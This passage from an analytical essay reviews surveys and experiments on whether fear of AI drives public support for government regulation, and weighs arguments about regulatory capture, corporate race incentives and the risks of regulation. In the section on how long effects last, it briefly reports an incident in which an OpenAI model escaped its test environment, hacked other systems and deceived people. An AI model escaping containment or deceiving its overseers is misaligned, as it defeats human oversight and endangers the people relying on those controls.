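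In the network, fear that AI will become uncontrollable is linked to support for legal requirements only through opinions about the EU's proposed rules. Among people who strongly agreed that they had this fear, 48% thought the EU rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. But about 90% of all respondents wanted some legal requirements for AI, including 92% of those who thought the EU rules were appropriate and 73% of those who thought them too strict. Combining these probabilities gives support for legal requirements of about 91% among the most fearful people and 88% among the least fearful.

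Cremaschi and colleagues report a much starker contrast. By their index of influence, fear of uncontrollable AI explains 87.7% of the variance in opinions about the EU rules but only 0.4% of the variance in support for legal requirements. The index may rank the influences correctly, but fear cannot explain 87.7% of the differences between individuals. By the paper's own probabilities, fear explains about 9% of the variation in whether people find the rules too weak, which is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.3.

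These studies suggest that worry is more closely related to how much control people want than to whether they want any. The correlation between worry and support is about 0.6 for slowdowns and bans, 0.3 for stricter EU rules and 0.1 for the view that AI requires regulation. The studies differ in country, year and method, so the exact differences between these correlations mean little. But their order makes sense, because nearly everyone wants some regulation, while a ban divides people more and fear of AI is an obvious reason to favour one.

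### Wanting safety and wanting the state

Someone may want AI to be safe without wanting the government to make it safe. Most surveys cannot separate these preferences because they present government regulation as the way to get safety. Lundgren and Tallberg separated them with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between hypothetical options whose features vary at random.

Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each about the workplace, policing and war. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation, came from either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Because the combinations were random, proposals for safety and proposals for innovation were alike on average in every other way, so if people chose the safety proposals more often, safety must have been the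 reason.

Aiming a proposal at safety rather than innovation raised the chance that people would choose it from about 44% to 56%, or by 12.5 percentage points. Proposals written by government rather than firms gained only 2.9 points. International rules had the same small advantage over national ones.

People who saw AI mainly as a risk preferred safety over innovation much more strongly than people who saw it mainly as an opportunity. The two groups differed less in their preferences between government and firms. In this experiment, worry predicted what people wanted rules to achieve better than it predicted who they wanted to make them. This weakens the case for the correlation Tabarrok described, at least if he meant one between worry and faith in government control.

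The two preferences also come apart across countries. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance of being chosen.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22 | 5 |
| Germany | 21 | 6 |
| United States | 17 | 3 |
| South Africa | 14 | −3* |
| Brazil | 9 | −3 |
| India | 3* | 2* |
| China | 1* | 10 |

*Too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

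Chinese respondents had the strongest preference for government and the weakest for safety. Brazilians preferred safety but leaned slightly towards rules written by companies. Preferences split similarly by social class. Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs with people who had none of these. The first group's preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for government was 8.6 points stronger. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison, but the differences are large for this experiment.

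People with more confidence in their government preferred government rules over company rules more strongly than people with less confidence did, but they were no more likely to think that AI requires regulation. This comparison, which was also unplanned, suggests that trust in government matters for which regulator people prefer but matters little for whether they want regulation. Bullock and colleagues' puzzle then seems less strange, because they asked mainly about slowing or stopping AI and hardly at all about who should be in charge.

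The experiment found only a small preference for government, whereas the AI Policy Institute's poll found a large one. Respondents to the poll had to guess what the companies' rules would achieve, but every proposal in the experiment stated its purpose. People probably care less about who wrote a proposal once they know it is meant to protect them. If so, part of the apparent support for government in ordinary polls reflects a desire for safety, which respondents think the government is most likely to provide.

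One limit of the experiment is that choosing between two proposals shows which one people preferred, but not whether they wanted either. However, respondents also rated each proposal from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", and even proposals with the less popular features scored above the midpoint on average. A bigger limit is that respondents weren't told how strict the rules would be or what would happen to a firm that broke them. Also, no technology company has to keep a promise of safety made in an invented proposal, and people might trust such a promise less from a real company.

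The preference for government also varied with the use of AI, from 4.6 points in policing and 3.4 points in war to close to zero in the workplace. The state is the main user of AI in policing and war, so respondents who chose government in those areas were letting it write the rules for its own forces. They may have been thinking less about restraining the state than about keeping private firms out of decisions about arrests and weapons.

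### Experts and officials

Surveys of people who build or govern AI could show whether the correlation holds among the better informed, but many don't measure views on government control. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field surveyed 111 academics, engineers and safety researchers who work on AI. The paper reports no question about government or regulation. The closest is about when people should build AGI, which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The options ranged from "never" to "as fast as possible".

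How soon experts wanted AGI had one of the strongest correlations in the survey with how serious they thought the risk was. For example, experts who thought that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI tended to want AGI sooner. But an expert who wants AGI later may not want government control, because they may want laboratories to hold back voluntarily or expect governments to make the race worse. About 10% of those invited took part, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, so the sample could exaggerate how neatly experts divide into camps.

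*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters. Respondents rated the likelihood and impact of 18 dangers, from biased algorithms to the collapse of civilisation, then said how fast AI should develop and who should manage its risks. Voters rated the dangers as more likely and more harmful than experts did, and more of them wanted development to slow down. But voters were also more wary than experts of letting national governments manage the risks. More than half of each group preferred an international option that combined treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental organisations.

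The more worried group therefore wanted more restraint but a smaller role for national government, much as in the conjoint experiment. But this is a comparison between two groups, so it does not show that the most worried voters were the ones who wanted a slowdown. Voters and machine learning researchers differ in many ways besides worry. The experts may also be unusual, since only 1.5% of the 8,000 invited took part.

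In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, the broadest of these surveys, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) asked elected officials in US counties, cities and townships about AI's likely effects and about many policies. They surveyed 524 officials in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 504 in 2023, after it. Between the two surveys, the share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%, and the share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%.

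Worry and support rose together, as they would if one caused the other. But ChatGPT also led to a wave of news coverage and proposed laws, which could have made regulation seem normal even to officials who were no more afraid than before. Party differences give another reason to doubt that worry is the whole explanation. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most of the risks and benefits, yet 84% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans favoured regulation in 2023. A year earlier, the figures were 75% and 43%, so the gap had halved.

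## Experiments that try to change people's worry

To find out whether worry makes people want government control, researchers have to make some people more worried and leave others alone. A survey measures only the worry people already have, which is correlated with their other traits, such as distrust of companies. In an experiment, a computer randomly chooses who reads an alarming article, so readers and non-readers are alike on average in party, age, trust and prior support for regulation. If the readers then support regulation more, and the gap is too large to be chance, the article must have caused it.

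Experiments that randomly assign people to read an article about AI are better evidence about the effect of warnings than about the effect of worry. The article's facts, its tone or the hint it often gives about what to do could also change readers' minds, so random assignment does not prove that worry was the cause.

### Warnings about everyday harms

In a May 2024 framing experiment with 3,165 American adults, some participants read a mock news article of about 400 words on the dangers of AI. Others read a similar article on its benefits, and a control group read only a one-sentence definition. The article on dangers described everyday harms, such as surveillance and students who never learn to write. On seven-point scales, it moved readers 0.67 points towards the view that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, but raised the importance they gave to federal regulation by only 0.21 points.

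If the article raised support only by making readers more worried about the risks, each extra point of worry added about 0.3 points of support (0.21 / 0.67). But the article also reduced readers' faith that science solves problems without creating new ones, which could also make people want regulation, so the true effect of worry is probably below 0.3.

The article on AI's benefits made readers 0.24 points more optimistic but did not measurably reduce their support for regulation. Optimism may still affect support as much as worry does. If so, a 0.24-point rise in optimism would lower support by only about 0.07 points, and the experiment could not reliably detect effects smaller than about 0.15. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article, so nobody in it was removed for this reason. If careful readers support regulation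 more than skimmers do, support would look too high in both article groups.

Shorter warnings seem to have less effect. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) showed some participants a single sentence saying that some people think AI could end humanity. Among those who saw it, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who did not.

The largest experiment on demand for government action was about jobs. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI by a fictional politician, while a control group read no statement. Asked whether politicians should intervene, 64% of the control group said yes. The table shows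 by how many percentage points each statement raised or lowered that share.

| Statement | Politicians should intervene | Mentions job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear change |

The pessimistic statement changed the answer of about one person in fifteen. Even this effect may not come from worry alone, because the politician in the statement also promised policies to protect workers, which may have given readers the idea that politicians should act.

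The pattern was less clear when Battiston and colleagues asked about particular policies. Reading any of the three statements slightly raised support for constraints on big technology companies, and the optimistic one raised it about as much as the pessimistic one. Apparently, thinking about AI for a few minutes was enough to raise support. But a tax on robots was more popular among people who had read the pessimistic statement than among those who had read the optimistic one.

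A threat to a person's own job may have more specific effects. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment by Anelli and colleagues in which workers watched videos of a language model doing the main task of their occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation but not for ordinary redistribution.

### Fear and the belief that regulation would work

For her master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles warning about AI. All three said that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or misalignment. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one stressed promising work to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

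The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% called the existential risk from AI extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. Its readers were also a third as likely as the control group to call the risk extremely low.

Roniger then asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs. All three articles raised support. Average support was highest among people who read the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were not statistically significant, so the study does not show that hope persuades people better than fear. Still, if fear were all that mattered, the fearful article should have raised support the most.

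Her explanation is that fear did increase support for the agency, but readers of the hopeful article found it more credible and were more convinced that regulation would work. This would matter for Tabarrok's argument. If people support regulation partly because they expect it to work, persuading them that governments regulate badly should reduce their support, even if they stay just as afraid of AI.

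The fearful article did the most to raise support for a six-month pause on some AI development. People who felt afraid were more likely to support the pause, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to. Similarly, in the surveys, perceived risk was more closely related to support for slowdowns and bans than to support for regulation in general. A pause may also require less faith in the regulator, since telling companies to stop is simpler than deciding which systems are safe.

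The evidence for the explanation about effectiveness is weaker than the evidence from comparing the articles. Roniger randomised the articles but not the feelings and beliefs people had after reading them. Someone who already wants a federal agency will probably say that one would work. The link between expected effectiveness and support is therefore a correlation, even though it comes from an experiment.

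Two experiments on other risks in *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) illustrate how such analyses can go badly wrong. Participants used an AI tool to write stories in which a danger affected their own lives, while a comparison group used it to write about something unrelated. In the first experiment, on cuts to science funding (1,007 people), the stories made the problem feel 0.80 standard deviations closer but raised support for funding by only 0.10, too little to distinguish from zero. Yet according to the standard analysis, feeling closer to the problem raised support by 0.33, more than three times the total effect. Either something else about the stories lowered support by 0.23, or people who already cared about science funding both felt closer to the problem and wanted more money spent on it. Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that these estimates don't establish causation,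 because they did not randomise closeness.

Their second experiment, with 894 people, was about cyberattacks against satellites. The stories increased closeness by a similar amount, 0.90 standard deviations, but this time support for protective policies rose by 0.67. Making a danger feel personal can evidently change policy views a lot on one issue and hardly at all on another. Part of the difference may be due to the questions, since the second experiment measured support in more detail. Either way, the effect of worry on support for AI regulation can't be inferred from studies of other dangers alone.

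Roniger acknowledges that this was her first study of this kind, that she tested too many things without robust hypotheses, and that she had trouble choosing the statistical methods, which led to "a bit of a mess". With many outcomes and several possible methods, some results will look significant by chance. She also wrote the articles herself and agreed, in a reply to a reader, that they differed in more than their emotional tone. The safest finding is that all three articles raised support for an agency, because it needs only a comparison with the control group.

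In the same reply, she said that Republicans already saw more risk from AI but were less supportive of regulating it. Polls from autumn 2026 found Democrats more worried, so the first part of her remark may no longer hold. It still shows how an average effect can hide differences between groups. An article can frighten everyone but persuade only people with no prior objection to federal agencies to support regulation.

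### Whether fear of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics, including Bender and Hanna, argue that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. If so, campaigns about extinction could raise support for a pause while weakening demand for rules on bias or job loss. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this argument in three experiments with 10,800 people in total. They ran the first and third in the United States, and the second in both the United States and the United Kingdom.

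Participants saw five news headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, except for a control group, which saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only their content differed. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

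Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms by 0.18 points.

The strongest evidence for the distraction argument came from the second experiment, where the same kind of headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of ten. That result narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. It estimated a rise of 0.11 points, with a margin of error that excludes a fall of more than about 0.2 points. One worry does not seem to displace another in individual readers, at least right after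 they read a few headlines. A legislature could still be distracted, because it has time for only a few bills.

These experiments don't show whether fear of extinction makes people want government control. Hoes and Gilardi measured support for AI governance and policies in their second experiment, and also used a petition for responsible AI development as an outcome, but their article doesn't report either result.

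Warning about extinction may be a poor way to get people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact their representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Respondents saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. A message scores well if people pick it as most compelling more often than as least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last.

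This method ranks messages against each other but does not measure whether any of them changes people's minds. The weakest of six themes could still increase support for regulation, as Roniger's articles did. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, so the ranking does not show that people are unmoved by catastrophes in general. With only three messages per theme, the exact wording also matters. One odd sentence about an AI therapist made the whole mental health theme perform worse. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work in advocacy and communications, conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. Their data support the narrower claim that people find other themes more compelling.

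### Surveys before and after a warning

Researchers can compare people's answers before and after a warning without a control group, but this makes it harder to tell what caused any change. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the danger of superhuman AI. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments, after which the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of the 89 people, out of about 180 who attended, who completed a survey both before and after the event.

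Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50% to 70%, a move of only one range among the seven they could choose from. The average rose by about 6 percentage points. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

The event very probably caused the shift, since these people changed their answers in little more than an hour and nothing in the outside world is likely to have changed their minds in that time. But the survey can't show how it did so. Soares's arguments may have persuaded the audience, or the audience may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, even though the survey was anonymous. A control group at a talk on another subject would have shown how much answers change just because people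 are asked twice. To separate persuasion from pressure, the organisers would also have needed, for example, a similar talk by a speaker who argued the opposite.

The results may not apply to other people either. People who come to a talk with that title are unusual, and 93% agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some may have left because the talk did not convince them.

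People who said they knew little about the topic raised their estimates by 12 points on average, while the ten self-described experts lowered theirs by 4, though two of them account for that whole drop. The difference fits the idea that arguments matter more when they are new. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when the discussion could have changed how much people thought they had known.

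The survey had no question about regulation. The question about probability assumed that nobody would interfere with the companies, so a person who answered 70% may have thought that government control would reduce the probability a great deal or not at all.

Background changes become a serious problem when more time passes between the two measurements. The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* reports surveys of 350 Americans in April 2023, divided into seven groups of 50 that each saw a different article or video. Average concern about extinction from AI rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points out of 10. But even before seeing anything, 12% named AI as a possible cause of human extinction, up from 7% in a similar survey taken four months earlier, shortly after ChatGPT's release. If a campaign had run over those months, the increase could easily have been mistaken for its effect.

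Noah Wilson asked about regulation in a pilot study in which people read a three-minute article on superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. As in opinion polls, these are separate totals, so as few as 8% of readers may be in both groups. The study had no control group, so some of the change could also come from readers giving the answers they thought Wilson wanted.

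### How long the effects last and what people do

Almost all of these studies measured opinions within minutes of the treatment. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their participants again about two months later and found no remaining difference between the groups in demand for intervention or in support for any specific policy. The groups were small enough that the survey could have missed an effect of about three points, though there was no sign of one. Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government, which both happened between the two surveys, may also have erased any remaining effect.

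Worry may still have a lasting influence, because years of repeated news could have effects that fade much more slowly than those of a single fictional statement. Real events may also be more persuasive than warnings. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) describes focus groups in which participants reacted moment by moment to messages about AI. In July, quotations from the heads of AI companies failed to convince conservatives that catastrophe was a real possibility. In August, the researchers replaced the quotations with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Participants then found the catastrophic risks much more plausible. However, the researchers had also changed other parts of the script, and there was no control group, so the account of the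 incident may not explain all of the difference.

Expressing support in a survey also takes almost no effort. Almost 43% of Battiston and colleagues' participants said they would sign a petition about AI and automation, but only around 3% signed one on the website Change.org. Inconvenience probably explains part of this drop, since the link came at the end of the survey. More importantly, the pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention but had no significant effect on willingness to sign, which suggests that it didn't make people more ready to press politicians to act.

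### The missing test of government failure

These experiments show how people respond when they hear more about the dangers of AI but nothing about the danger that a government will regulate AI badly or abuse its power over it. The AI Policy Institute's poll paired policies with objections, but it was not an experiment. In June, Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered an experiment, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, that will measure support for AI regulation after participants watch videos on how technology can replace or assist workers. The control video is also about economics, which makes the comparison fairer than showing the control group no video, but none of the videos is about government failure.

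Engagious came closest, because participants raised the subject themselves. Conservatives mistrusted bureaucracy and accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation". Some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or the government to enforce them incompetently, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Both groups still supported the measures, and in the first round they did so whether or not they worried about future catastrophe.

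An experiment could test Tabarrok's argument by randomly assigning people to read about AI's dangers, a regulator's failures, both, or neither. If reading about the failures lowered frightened readers' support for government control, that would mean they had been expecting the state to regulate well. If their support didn't fall, their view would be closer to that of Kokotajlo, who expects regulation to go wrong often but wants to try it anyway.

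## Arguments about the state as regulator

Tabarrok argues against regulating AI by predicting what officials will do about it, based on what they gain and lose by their decisions. He describes a government as thousands of people who each pursue their own welfare and whose aims are only loosely aligned.

### What officials gain and lose

In his view, officials have little reason to act on existential risk, because nearly all the harm would fall outside their country's borders or after their time in office. He cites how governments handle similar harms, running up debts that future generations must repay and spending billions on fossil fuel subsidies while ignoring remedies for climate change such as a carbon tax.

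The comparison with debt and climate change is weaker if catastrophic AI is close. Those problems do most of their damage decades later, whereas anyone who expects catastrophic AI within five years expects it to kill today's voters and officials. Seth Herd, a commenter under the essay, adds that officials have children and grandchildren, and that very few officials yet understand the argument about extinction. Voters may also push officials to act, given how many Americans told Quinnipiac in September that they worry about human survival, though politicians can still ignore that worry if few people vote on it.

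Tabarrok also expects organised groups to win favours at everyone else's expense. A small group with a lot at stake will lobby hard for a rule that costs each member of the public a few dollars, which most won't notice. At the Senate hearing where Altman testified, senators asked about royalties for local news media and for the country singer Garth Brooks. The most serious form of this problem is regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms or groups that lawmakers meant to restrain.

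Tabarrok accepts that a government might write some reasonable rules against misuse, but he expects many harmful ones too, partly because of omission bias, the habit of judging harm from action more harshly than equal harm from inaction. Reporters will ask why a regulator approved a model that later helped a criminal, but probably nobody will find out if it blocked a model that would have helped doctors.

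He says that no government would consider rules against misalignment. That was accurate in April 2024, but it is now the most outdated part of his argument, since even officials in the Trump administration have begun to reconsider their scorn for AI safety.

Tabarrok warns that regulation can work against its purpose even when advocates get the laws they want. His example is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which makes American agencies study the environmental effects of a project before they approve it. The environmental movement of the 1970s won laws that restrict the federal government more tightly than almost anything else does. But oil and gas projects now have exemptions from NEPA that solar and wind farms lack, so a law meant to protect the environment slows the move away from fossil fuels. In a reply to a reader, Tabarrok says that this could happen even to well-chosen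 AI rules.

NEPA partly works against Tabarrok's argument, because it shows that a movement can get a government to act against its own interests for decades. The argument also has a gap, since most of it predicts neglect or waste rather than danger. A government that ignores misalignment leaves the risk unchanged, and paying royalties to Garth Brooks doesn't make an AI system harder to control. To show that regulation is unsafe, Tabarrok has to explain how it would increase the risk. His main reason is that states would keep building military AI while restricting everyone else, which is an argument about the state as a builder of AI.

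### What companies gain and lose

The case for regulation also starts from incentives, because it relies on the idea of market failure. In *Market Failure*, the economist David Friedman defines this as a situation in which everyone acts in their own rational interest and the group ends up worse off than if they had all done something else. His example is a line of five thousand men with spears facing a cavalry charge. Each man is safer if he runs, whatever the others do, but if they all run, the horsemen will cut them down.

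One source of market failure is an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no say in the decision. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, argues that developers could earn trillions of dollars from AI that can automate the whole economy, but that no court will make them pay damages if the same AI causes human extinction. Developers therefore have reason to rush and to spend too little on safety. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) likewise thinks AI companies are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm they cause, and concludes that the case for intervention is strong.

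Winter and Bullock acknowledge that developers have strong reasons to avoid a catastrophic failure, which would damage their reputations and invite harsh rules. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that markets discipline companies fairly well for accidents that hurt their own customers, who can buy from someone else, but poorly for catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, also finds that developers underinvest in safety research because rivals can use the results for free, and that founders of young companies tend to be overconfident.

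Competition makes the problem worse, even for a company that takes the danger to itself seriously. Suppose two companies race for a prize worth 100. If both are careful or both rush, each has an even chance of winning, but a company that rushes alone wins 80% of the time. Each company that rushes adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, in which nobody collects the prize. The table shows what one company can expect to win.

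| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 50 | 18 |
| Company rushes | 72 | 40 |

Each company does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. So both rush, and each can expect 40 instead of the 50 it could expect if both were careful. The chance of catastrophe is 20% instead of zero. These numbers are invented, but they show how both companies could be better off if someone forced them to be careful, even without counting any harm to outsiders.

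Companies can't easily do this for themselves. A promise to be careful means little if a rival can gain by breaking it. Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, also notes that developers who share safety information with each other may break antitrust law. A commenter under *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world*, a post that agrees with Tabarrok, argues that the task falls to the state because companies lack the incentive to protect everyone and non-profit organisations lack the power.

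Private alternatives still need the state. Trout wants a few major developers to insure each other against catastrophes, but expects this to happen only if a law requires it. Ball wants competing private bodies, licensed by the government, to certify developers. Developers who sign up would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. But the scheme is voluntary, so a company that wants to rush can stay out.

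### Who looks further ahead

A commenter called cousin_it asked Tabarrok why, if governments care only about what happens within their borders and terms of office, anyone should trust firms, "which only care about their own profit in the next quarter".

Tabarrok replied that firms take future costs into account better than governments do, because the price of an asset depends on what it will earn later. A farmer who exhausts the soil in the last season before retiring would get less for the farm, whereas a politician about to leave office has nothing comparable to sell.

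He is right that firms look beyond the next quarter. Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI companies that don't yet make a profit. But the companies are competing with each other for the future earnings these investors are waiting for, so planning for the long term can give them a reason to rush.

The farm example also works only because the soil belongs to the farmer. If the farmer poisons a river, the people downstream lose, and the price of the farm may not fall. Similarly, most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who don't own the company that caused it. If a company worth $1 trillion makes a decision that raises the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, a perfectly far-sighted stock market would mark the company down by about $10 billion. If each of 8 billion lives is worth even $1 million, the expected loss to humanity is $80 trillion,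 or 8,000 times as much.

By this measure, a selfish government has more reason for caution than a selfish company. A government that counted only the lives of 340 million Americans would put the loss at $3.4 trillion, about 4% of the total but 340 times the company's share. Tabarrok would object that no official personally loses $3.4 trillion, and that officials respond to their own rewards, not the nation's. That is fair, but cousin_it answered that if representatives cared only about themselves, they would all obey the highest bidder and democracy would be pointless. Democracy works to the extent that voters choose people who represent their interests, and those interests don't end with a term of office.

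Tabarrok conceded that firms' incentives are "very misaligned in important ways". For him the question is whether government would reliably improve them.

### Kokotajlo, Ngo and the size of the risk

Kokotajlo objected that Tabarrok was telling advocates of regulation something they already knew. He had brought up regulatory capture many times, and thought he had called it the most likely outcome. He said he left OpenAI partly because he was disillusioned with the kind of policy then under discussion, tests followed by safeguards, which he thought the big companies could easily capture. But he didn't think a high failure rate was a reason not to try. He compared regulation to surgery, which often goes badly but which doctors still perform on patients who will probably die without it.

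To guard against regulatory capture, he favors rules that are hard for companies to weaken. Companies would have to report what their systems can do and publish what goals and limits their AI is supposed to have and why they believe it has them. If a company's best argument is that its training probably worked because nobody has seen evidence of deception, the public would at least know that it has nothing better. He thinks a pause would also resist capture because it is simpler than most rules, which leaves companies less room to weaken it.

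The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that advocates had thought enough about how capture might itself increase existential risk, and said he had seen hardly any writing on it. He also rejected the argument that things are so bad that we have to try something. He quoted the researcher Scott Garrabrant's reply that if you think everything is doomed, your best hope is that you are wrong, and in that case you should avoid making things worse.

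Ngo's main point was that people who put the risk at 10% might no longer be natural allies of people who put it above 80%. He thought the strict regulation favoured by those with the higher estimate had a significant chance of causing an existential catastrophe itself, either through totalitarianism or because governments would be worse at alignment than companies.

Two people can agree about how governments behave and still disagree about a law because they start with different estimates of AI risk. Suppose a law would halve the existing risk but add a new risk of 10 percentage points. Someone who puts the existing risk at 80% should support the law, because they expect it to remove 40 points and add 10. Someone who puts it at 10% should oppose the law, because they expect it to remove 5 points and add 10.

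But the result depends on the policy adding 10 points of risk, and few policies would plausibly add that much. If a reporting rule removed only a tenth of the risk and added half a point, both people should support it. Kokotajlo asked Ngo which rules seriously proposed by people with very high estimates could cause a catastrophe. Ngo did not answer in that thread. Another commenter, Orpheus16, pointed out that many serious proposals, such as emergency planning, licences and technical standards, lie between doing nothing and a full pause. He or she suggested that people form alliances around policies instead of a shared level of worry. This seems right, since both groups should be able to support mild measures even though they disagree about drastic ones.

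Ngo's fear that governments would be worse at alignment applies mainly to governments that build AI. As another reader noted, governments can build it whether or not they regulate companies. A regulator might still harm alignment indirectly, for example by making companies' safety researchers work on the wrong problem.

### How regulation could raise the risk

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* describes this and three other failures in short stories. It doesn't predict that every story will come true, but it strongly predicts that more than one of the patterns will occur if heavy regulation passes. The stories are not evidence, but they are specific enough to suggest how to prevent each failure and how to tell whether it is happening.

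In the story about rules aimed at the wrong hazard, a safety researcher named Alice suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities that the standard tests missed. Her manager tells her to work only on getting the model approved by a federal agency. The agency objects that the model is slightly worse than the last one at recognising people with facial tattoos or heavy piercings. Everyone knows the rules are out of date, because Congress passed them before the discovery that worries Alice.

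Rules written around today's technology go out of date quickly. Ball says that many legal thresholds for powerful models would have missed the first reasoning models, which got much of their ability from extra training after the main training run. He would regulate companies instead of individual models. Winter and Bullock want legal definitions that officials can update faster than legislators can amend a statute. In *Rules for Robots*, the economist James Broughel recommends performance standards, which set a result and let companies decide how to reach it. Such standards would help with hazards that someone knows how to measure, but they would not have helped Alice, because nobody had a test for what she feared. A rule could instead reserve part of a safety team's time for dangers that are not on the list.

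Researchers could test whether this failure is happening by comparing the hours safety staff spend on research before and after a rule takes effect. Total hours matter more than the share of staff time, because a company that has to hire fifty people for compliance might also do more research, even if research's share falls. Investigators could also check whether serious incidents come from hazards the rules cover or from ones they miss.

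Two stories describe regulatory capture. In one, a small group can't get permission to use enough computing power for a harmless experiment on how models work, while large AI companies and arms manufacturers get approval easily because officials know them and wrote the forms with them in mind. In the other, a licensing law shuts down freely available models and leaves a few giant companies with a monopoly. Broughel similarly argues that licences for AI would keep out small firms and open-source developers, and that rules pile up over time in a way that favours large firms, which can best afford to comply. This is an example of government failure, in which the state causes the inefficiency.

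Large companies have a motive to seek such rules. On a Cato Institute podcast in 2026, the economist John Cochrane said that a company that has just spent $100 billion on a model with a useful life of about six months badly wants to keep out competitors who could build on its ideas. Companies in the race described earlier may also have a more innocent reason to ask for regulation, since each would be careful if its rivals had to be. The rules a company asks for should help show which motive it has. A company that wants to end the race should accept rules that are strictest for the largest developers, while one that wants protection should prefer rules that are expensive for newcomers.

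Sunset clauses, which end a licensing scheme unless lawmakers renew it, would limit the damage. Broughel would make renewal hard without strong evidence that the scheme works. Public reporting also gives officials fewer favours to hand out than permits do. Signs of capture would include exemptions tailored to particular companies and a much higher refusal rate for small applicants than for large ones, even though the small applicants' projects are no riskier.

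However, regulatory capture doesn't necessarily make a catastrophe more likely. As one reader of *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* observed, it would still limit the number of companies developing advanced AI. A cartel of three companies might overcharge customers, but it might also race less. Capture raises the risk mainly if it concentrates too much power or if it exempts the companies doing the most dangerous work, which is why Kokotajlo fears a selective pause.

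Regulation could also slow careful companies more than careless ones. Broughel warns that a pause or ban could hold back well-intentioned developers while rogue states and terrorists continue, and Herd thinks the biggest danger of regulation is that it could change who leads. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 5% if a careful company wins the race and 25% if a careless one does. If each is equally likely to win, the overall risk is 15%. If a rule slows only the careful company, so that the careless one wins 80% of the time, the risk rises to 21% (0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 25%). Even if the rule also made the careful company perfectly safe, the risk would be 20%.

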